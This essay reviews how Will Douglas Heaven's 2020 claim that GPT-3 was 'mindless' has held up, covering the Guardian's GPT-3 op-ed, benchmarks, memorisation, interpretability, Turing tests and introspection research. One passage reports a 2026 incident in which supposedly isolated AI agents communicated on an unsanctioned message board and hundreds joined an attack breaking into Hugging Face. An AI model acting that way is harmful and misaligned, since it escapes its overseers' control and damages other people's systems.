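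Porr generated eight essays, and Fontanella-Khan combined what she considered the most thought-provoking parts. The published piece was a little over 1,100 words. TechTalks' *The Guardian's GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here's why* (2020) reported that the raw material was 4,000 words, so the editors used roughly a quarter of it. In a note below the piece, the Guardian disclosed the prompt, the eight versions and the cutting, and said that editing it had been no different from editing a human writer.

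Critics objected that the headline did not match the small print. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming the spammers had composed *Hamlet*. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, said it would have been interesting to see the eight originals, and that splicing them misinformed people who don't read the fine print. Charlie Beckett, who ran a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, was less critical. He told Tobitt the result was "a reasonable piece of journalism" but found "more human than robot errors" in it.

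Fontanella-Khan replied that running one essay would have hidden GPT-3's range and that running all eight would have been too much. This is a fair editorial reason, and her piece may well represent, as she said, the best GPT-3 could do. But neither the model's critics nor its admirers can use it as evidence of what GPT-3 usually did. Diggit Magazine pointed out that the essay contradicts itself, because the speaker finds eradicating humanity "a rather useless endeavor" but also "will not be able to avoid destroying humankind". Diggit attributed this to the conflicting opinions in GPT-3's training text, but an editor joining passages from different essays could equally have caused it.

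Fontanella-Khan's comments also show how easily one person can hold both views of GPT-3. She spoke of moments when "the robot was really cheeky" and called one of its remarks "very perceptive", the habit Heaven had complained about. In the same interview she explained that it was "refracting back" the ways of speaking that people had put on the web, an explanation close to Heaven's scrapbook comparison.

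Readers had shared the *Guardian* piece more than 46,000 times by 11 September and more than 58,000 times by 14 September. There seems to be no public share count for Heaven's article. The *Guardian*'s critics did not cite him for support. The Next Web quoted reactions from Twitter, and TechTalks cited Marcus and Ernest Davis as evidence that GPT-3 didn't understand words like "eradicate".

### The magazine's follow-ups

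MIT Technology Review published Marcus and Davis's essay, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a month after Heaven's article. By then, they wrote, hundreds of media outlets had covered GPT-3, including the magazine. Their essay agrees with Heaven's headline but includes test questions and GPT-3's answers, which gave other writers something to cite. Dale, for example, used Heaven's article only as a sample headline, but quoted Marcus and Davis's verdict that GPT-3 was "a fluent spouter of bullshit" when he argued that its answers can't be trusted. The magazine therefore probably influenced the argument about understanding, but more through their essay than through Heaven's article.

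In 2021 the magazine put GPT-3 on its annual list of breakthrough technologies, under the title "Why GPT-3 is the best and worst of AI right now". Like the 2020 title, this one combines praise and criticism, but it doesn't call the model mindless. Calling GPT-3 a breakthrough doesn't strictly contradict the 2020 summary line, since a technology can be important without being a step towards true intelligence. But the 2021 title presents GPT-3 as a leading example of AI, including its faults.

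### What nobody measured

No known study isolates the effect of Heaven's article on the press or on public opinion. The study covering the nearest dates is *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026). Paluch used software to score the emotional tone of 14,752 articles from 14 US outlets, and compared the 30 days before each of three OpenAI releases with the 30 days after. The trend in tone worsened significantly only after GPT-3's release, changing from a slight, nonsignificant rise to a fall of about 0.03 standard deviations a day.

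Heaven's article can't have caused this, because Paluch dated the release to 28 May and the window closed more than three weeks before the article came out. GPT-3 may have had little to do with it either. The articles only had to contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", and in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its own system. News like that could have made coverage of AI more negative even if GPT-3 had not been released.

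The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, examines AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo*. It found less plain hype than critics of journalism had assumed. The newspapers tended to treat AI's impact as unavoidable and its direction as uncertain. If this was already true in 2020, Heaven's scepticism was less of a correction to the press than it might seem now. But a study of three newspapers over three years can't show what effect one magazine article had.

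A better test would compare coverage from before and after 20 July to see how often journalists denied that GPT-3 understood anything. Even then, a change could be due to the demonstrations, Altman's tweet or Heaven's article, which all came within days of one another.

Any effect the article had was probably limited to people who already followed technology, since few others had reason to hold a view on GPT-3. Most readers couldn't check Heaven's verdict for themselves. In December 2020 GPT-3 still had a waiting list, which Dale presumed was long, and leaked prices started at $100 a month for anything beyond a small free allowance. OpenAI didn't drop the waiting list until November 2021.

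ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, opened to everyone on 30 November 2022 and had more than a million users within days. But Columbia Journalism Review found that online news coverage didn't really pick up until January and February 2023, when companies such as Microsoft began adding the technology to existing products.

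## How has its verdict held up since ChatGPT?

### Heaven's later writing

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Heaven covered it under the headline "ChatGPT is OpenAI's latest fix for GPT-3. It's slick but still spews nonsense", which, like the 2020 headline, praises before it criticizes. Anyone with a browser could now check the criticism, and other reporters were finding the same fault. Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* reported that ChatGPT still occasionally gave out misinformation and that users could manipulate it into giving dangerous answers.

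Heaven returned to his 2020 article in *What is AI?* (2024), a long essay for which he interviewed people on both sides of the argument. He recalled his line that "the greatest trick AI ever pulled was convincing the world it exists" and added, "I still think that", because people are "hardwired to see intelligence in things that behave in certain ways", whether it is there or not. He was more careful about the models themselves than the old headline, writing that he couldn't tell whether there was "magic" in them. The words "completely mindless" appear in his summary of Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a model trained only on text learns the form of a language without its meaning. He doesn't adopt that conclusion, and he ends by asking both camps to "agree on what we don't know".

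He has been firmer about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, called a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Two months later, in *The great AI hype correction of 2025*, he wrote that large language models are not the doorway to AGI, which is close to the summary line of the 2020 article. The first claim weakens the second as a criticism of language models, because if AGI is only a dream, no technology leads to it.

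By September 2026 Heaven was writing about much more capable systems. That month Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of language models, and the heads of three rival laboratories agreed. Part of the background was an attack in July, in which OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?* (2026), Heaven blamed flawed training rather than excessive cleverness. He may be right about the cause, but badly trained agents can still be good at breaking into computers.

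A few days later Heaven and his colleague Grace Huckins answered readers' questions in *Could AI really kill us all? Your questions, answered.* (2026). Huckins signed one of the two answers to "Am I going to die?" The other, presumably his, rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone, but says a swarm of agents might attack vital infrastructure and that this no longer feels as far-fetched as it once did. The harms he listed in 2020 were misinformation bots and cheating on homework.

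### Common sense after GPT-3

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of all 157 of Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's tests on later models. The results would be hard to interpret now because a new model may have been trained on the answers. Their grape juice story, for example, has been on the web since August 2020.

Larger tests give a better comparison, though they have the same weakness to some degree. In HellaSwag, a model chooses which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. GPT-3 scored 79.3% with examples in the prompt, and OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023, against about 95.6% for people. On WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, the score rose from 77.7% to 87.5%, against 94% for people. OpenAI used slightly different numbers of examples for the two models, but that can't explain gains of this size. Sébastien Bubeck, then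 at Microsoft, told Heaven that he had been trying and failing to get language models to solve school mathematics problems such as "xy = 0; what are x and y?" He had expected that this would need something fundamentally different, but GPT-4 got them right at once.

Melanie Mitchell, who had tried letter puzzles on GPT-3 in 2020, has looked for failures that high scores might hide. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave similar puzzles to people and to OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but put the alphabet in a different order, which the prompt spelled out. People still did well, but the models' scores fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' skill depended on having seen the ordinary alphabet so often.

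Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the made-up alphabets also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models were bad at for reasons unrelated to analogy. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run a short program to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. This repeats the dispute of 2020, and it is hard to call either result decisive, but needing help with counting is a narrower problem than being unable to draw analogies.

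All three models are now old. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell discusses her more recent view that AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do and that researchers need better ways of measuring what it does. This criticism is much more modest than "a total lack of common sense". A system can have plenty of common sense but acquire it differently from a person, and fail where no person would.

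### Copying, measured from outside and inside

Researchers can now measure how much text a model has memorised. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave models the first part of passages from books and calculated how likely each model was to continue with exactly the words that came next. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released for anyone to download, had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) without a mistake for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. For most of the other books they tried, the share was tiny. The model probably memorised so much of *Harry Potter* because the web is full of quotations from it, and models memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

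So the scrapbook comparison is literally true of some of a language model's contents. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out about the rest. Futurism, drawing on a feature in MIT Technology Review, describes tools that Anthropic scientists built to trace what happens in a model as it performs a task. One of those scientists, Josh Batson, called the work "very much a biological type of analysis".

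*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin". It might have memorized that answer to the whole phrase, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers took three steps to try to find out which it had done.

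1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using units that are easier to interpret. Many of these units respond to one recognisable thing. Some were active for Texas, for example, and others pushed the model towards naming a capital city.

2. They traced which units had influenced which. "Dallas" had activated the Texas units. These, together with the units for naming a capital, had raised the probability of "Austin".

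3. They interfered. They turned down the Texas units inside the model, turned up the ones for California, and left the sentence alone. The model now answered "Sacramento".

The third step is the important one because, if the model had only looked up a stored link between Dallas and Austin, changing its internal representation of the state should not have produced the capital of California. The researchers also found a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly recalling the answer and partly working it out. They reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas result can't be generalised to everything a model writes.

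The same team studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of units estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. The Anthropic model had learned some principles of arithmetic, though not the ones children learn at school. In his 2023 *New Yorker* essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang had noted that GPT-3's arithmetic got much worse with longer numbers, and he took this as a sign that it had never learned the principles.

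Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Heaven about a similar finding. Her team had found that a model used the same internal encoding to get from France to Paris as from Poland to Warsaw. When he said that almost sounded smart, she answered, "No, it's literally a lookup table." Lookup tables have a bad reputation in this debate because of the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that answers every possible question by finding a reply that programmers had entered in advance. Block said it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". Pavlick was struck that her model had built its table without anyone entering it. Someone who thinks Block's machine is stupid because all the intelligence belongs to its programmers would need a different reason to dismiss Pavlick's model.

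The new mathematics of 2026 is even harder to describe as cutting and pasting. On 23 November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. To get the permanent, you choose one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them together, do the same for every other such choice, and add up the products. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a table with n rows in roughly n³ steps. The proofs establish that no similar shortcut exists for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of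 n. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

No model could have copied a proof of VP ≠ VNP, because none existed. The model may have combined known techniques in a new way, but most human mathematicians do that too. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, had argued earlier that year in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026) that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. That may be true of some of them, but it is hard to make that case for a question on which specialists had been stuck for more than 45 years.

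### Was GPT-3 a step towards these systems?

None of this shows that GPT-3 could have done the same with a better prompt. Developers have changed a lot about their models since 2020, not just their size.

The first big change was training on human feedback. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in early 2022, people wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusted the language model to produce answers that would rank highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a report from the week after ChatGPT's launch, describes ChatGPT as a GPT-3.5 model trained like InstructGPT, but on conversations.

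Developers next trained models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers, letting them write out long chains of working, and reinforcing the working that led to correct results. In 2024, OpenAI's first such model, o1, solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model from the same year, solved 12%. Developers also gave models tools to search the web, run programs and test their own code, and began using many copies of a model on one problem.

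One can read this history as refuting the forecast that GPT-3 "won't bring us closer to true intelligence". ChatGPT descended directly from GPT-3, and Heaven himself called it a "fix" for the older model. The later methods also need a model that, like GPT-3, has already learned a lot from text, because reinforcement can only strengthen good working that the model sometimes produces. On this reading, predicting text supplied most of the ability, and the later training made it reliable.

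The jump from 12% to 74% can also support the opposite reading. If a different kind of training accounts for so much of the improvement, then larger versions of GPT-3 might never have improved that much, and people who expected intelligence from scale alone were wrong about the method. Some think even the newer systems will need something besides language. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026), grants that language models have turned out "far more grounded than critics expected", but connects the industry's obsession with them to an old habit of equating language with intelligence.

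The first reading fits the 2020 wording better, because GPT-3 could bring something closer by contributing to it, without being sufficient. Someone can still defend the forecast by denying that today's systems are any nearer to true intelligence, as Heaven nearly did in December 2025. That defence has become harder to make since November 2026, and it depends on a definition of "true intelligence" that the original article never gave.

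### Who takes what for a mind

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reports the best-known recent Turing test. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine half the time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to write like a shy young person who knew internet slang, and 36% of the time without that instruction. They picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

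The difference between 73% and 36% came entirely from a change in the prompt. GPT-4.5 was equally intelligent in both conditions, so a test that gives such different results is measuring impersonation as much as intelligence. Block had asked whether the question of a machine's thinking could really depend on "how gullible human interrogators tend to be".

Heaven's complaint was about people who know they are talking to a machine. In 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the US how capable they thought ChatGPT was of having experiences. About a third said it definitely was not, and the other two thirds gave it at least some capacity. People who used ChatGPT more tended to rate its capacity higher. This is decent evidence that many users credit chatbots with minds, though the two thirds include everyone who rated ChatGPT only slightly above zero. Saying that people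 credit chatbots with minds too readily also assumes that those people are wrong.

People can grow attached to a machine without being confused about what it is. Heaven interviewed Dor Skuler, whose company makes ElliQ, a lamp-like talking robot for older people. Many users are in their eighties and nineties, and some call it a roommate. Skuler said the company takes the robot back if a customer seems not to realise it is a computer.

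Early in 2026 readers also made the opposite mistake, marvelling at bots whose posts were partly the work of people. Moltbook, a social network supposedly reserved for AI agents, opened on 28 January and became famous within hours. Heaven's *Moltbook was peak AI theater* (2026), in a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted in *On Moltbook* (2026), reported that people posing as bots had written many of the most popular comments. Even the posts that bots had written were "more puppetry than autonomy", since people had set up the accounts and told the bots how to behave. This is probably the best support Heaven's fourth claim has received, because here it is known who was writing.

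### Understanding without experience

Chiang was still arguing the sceptical side in June 2026. People arguing the other side have become more careful about what they claim. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, begins with Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be someone. Access consciousness means only that information is available to many parts of a mind at once, which an outside observer could in principle describe completely. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't need either kind, and that where they do need access consciousness, current models can have it, but he doesn't argue that the models have experiences.

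If Masley is right, a model could understand a question about toasters without experiencing anything. His opponents can reply that understanding without experience is only an imitation, but then they have to explain what the imitation can't do, and they have had fewer possible answers every year.

Researchers have also begun testing whether models can detect their own internal states. A model's account of itself is poor evidence, because it was trained on countless human descriptions of inner life. For example, when the Anthropic model that added 36 and 59 was asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but the researchers had seen it use a different method.

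Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described a way around this problem in October 2025. He recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one trial the model answered that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything on the subject, so it can't have inferred the answer by rereading its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, so the ability is real but unreliable. Lindsey did not claim that it shows phenomenal consciousness, and a system could monitor its own states without feeling anything.
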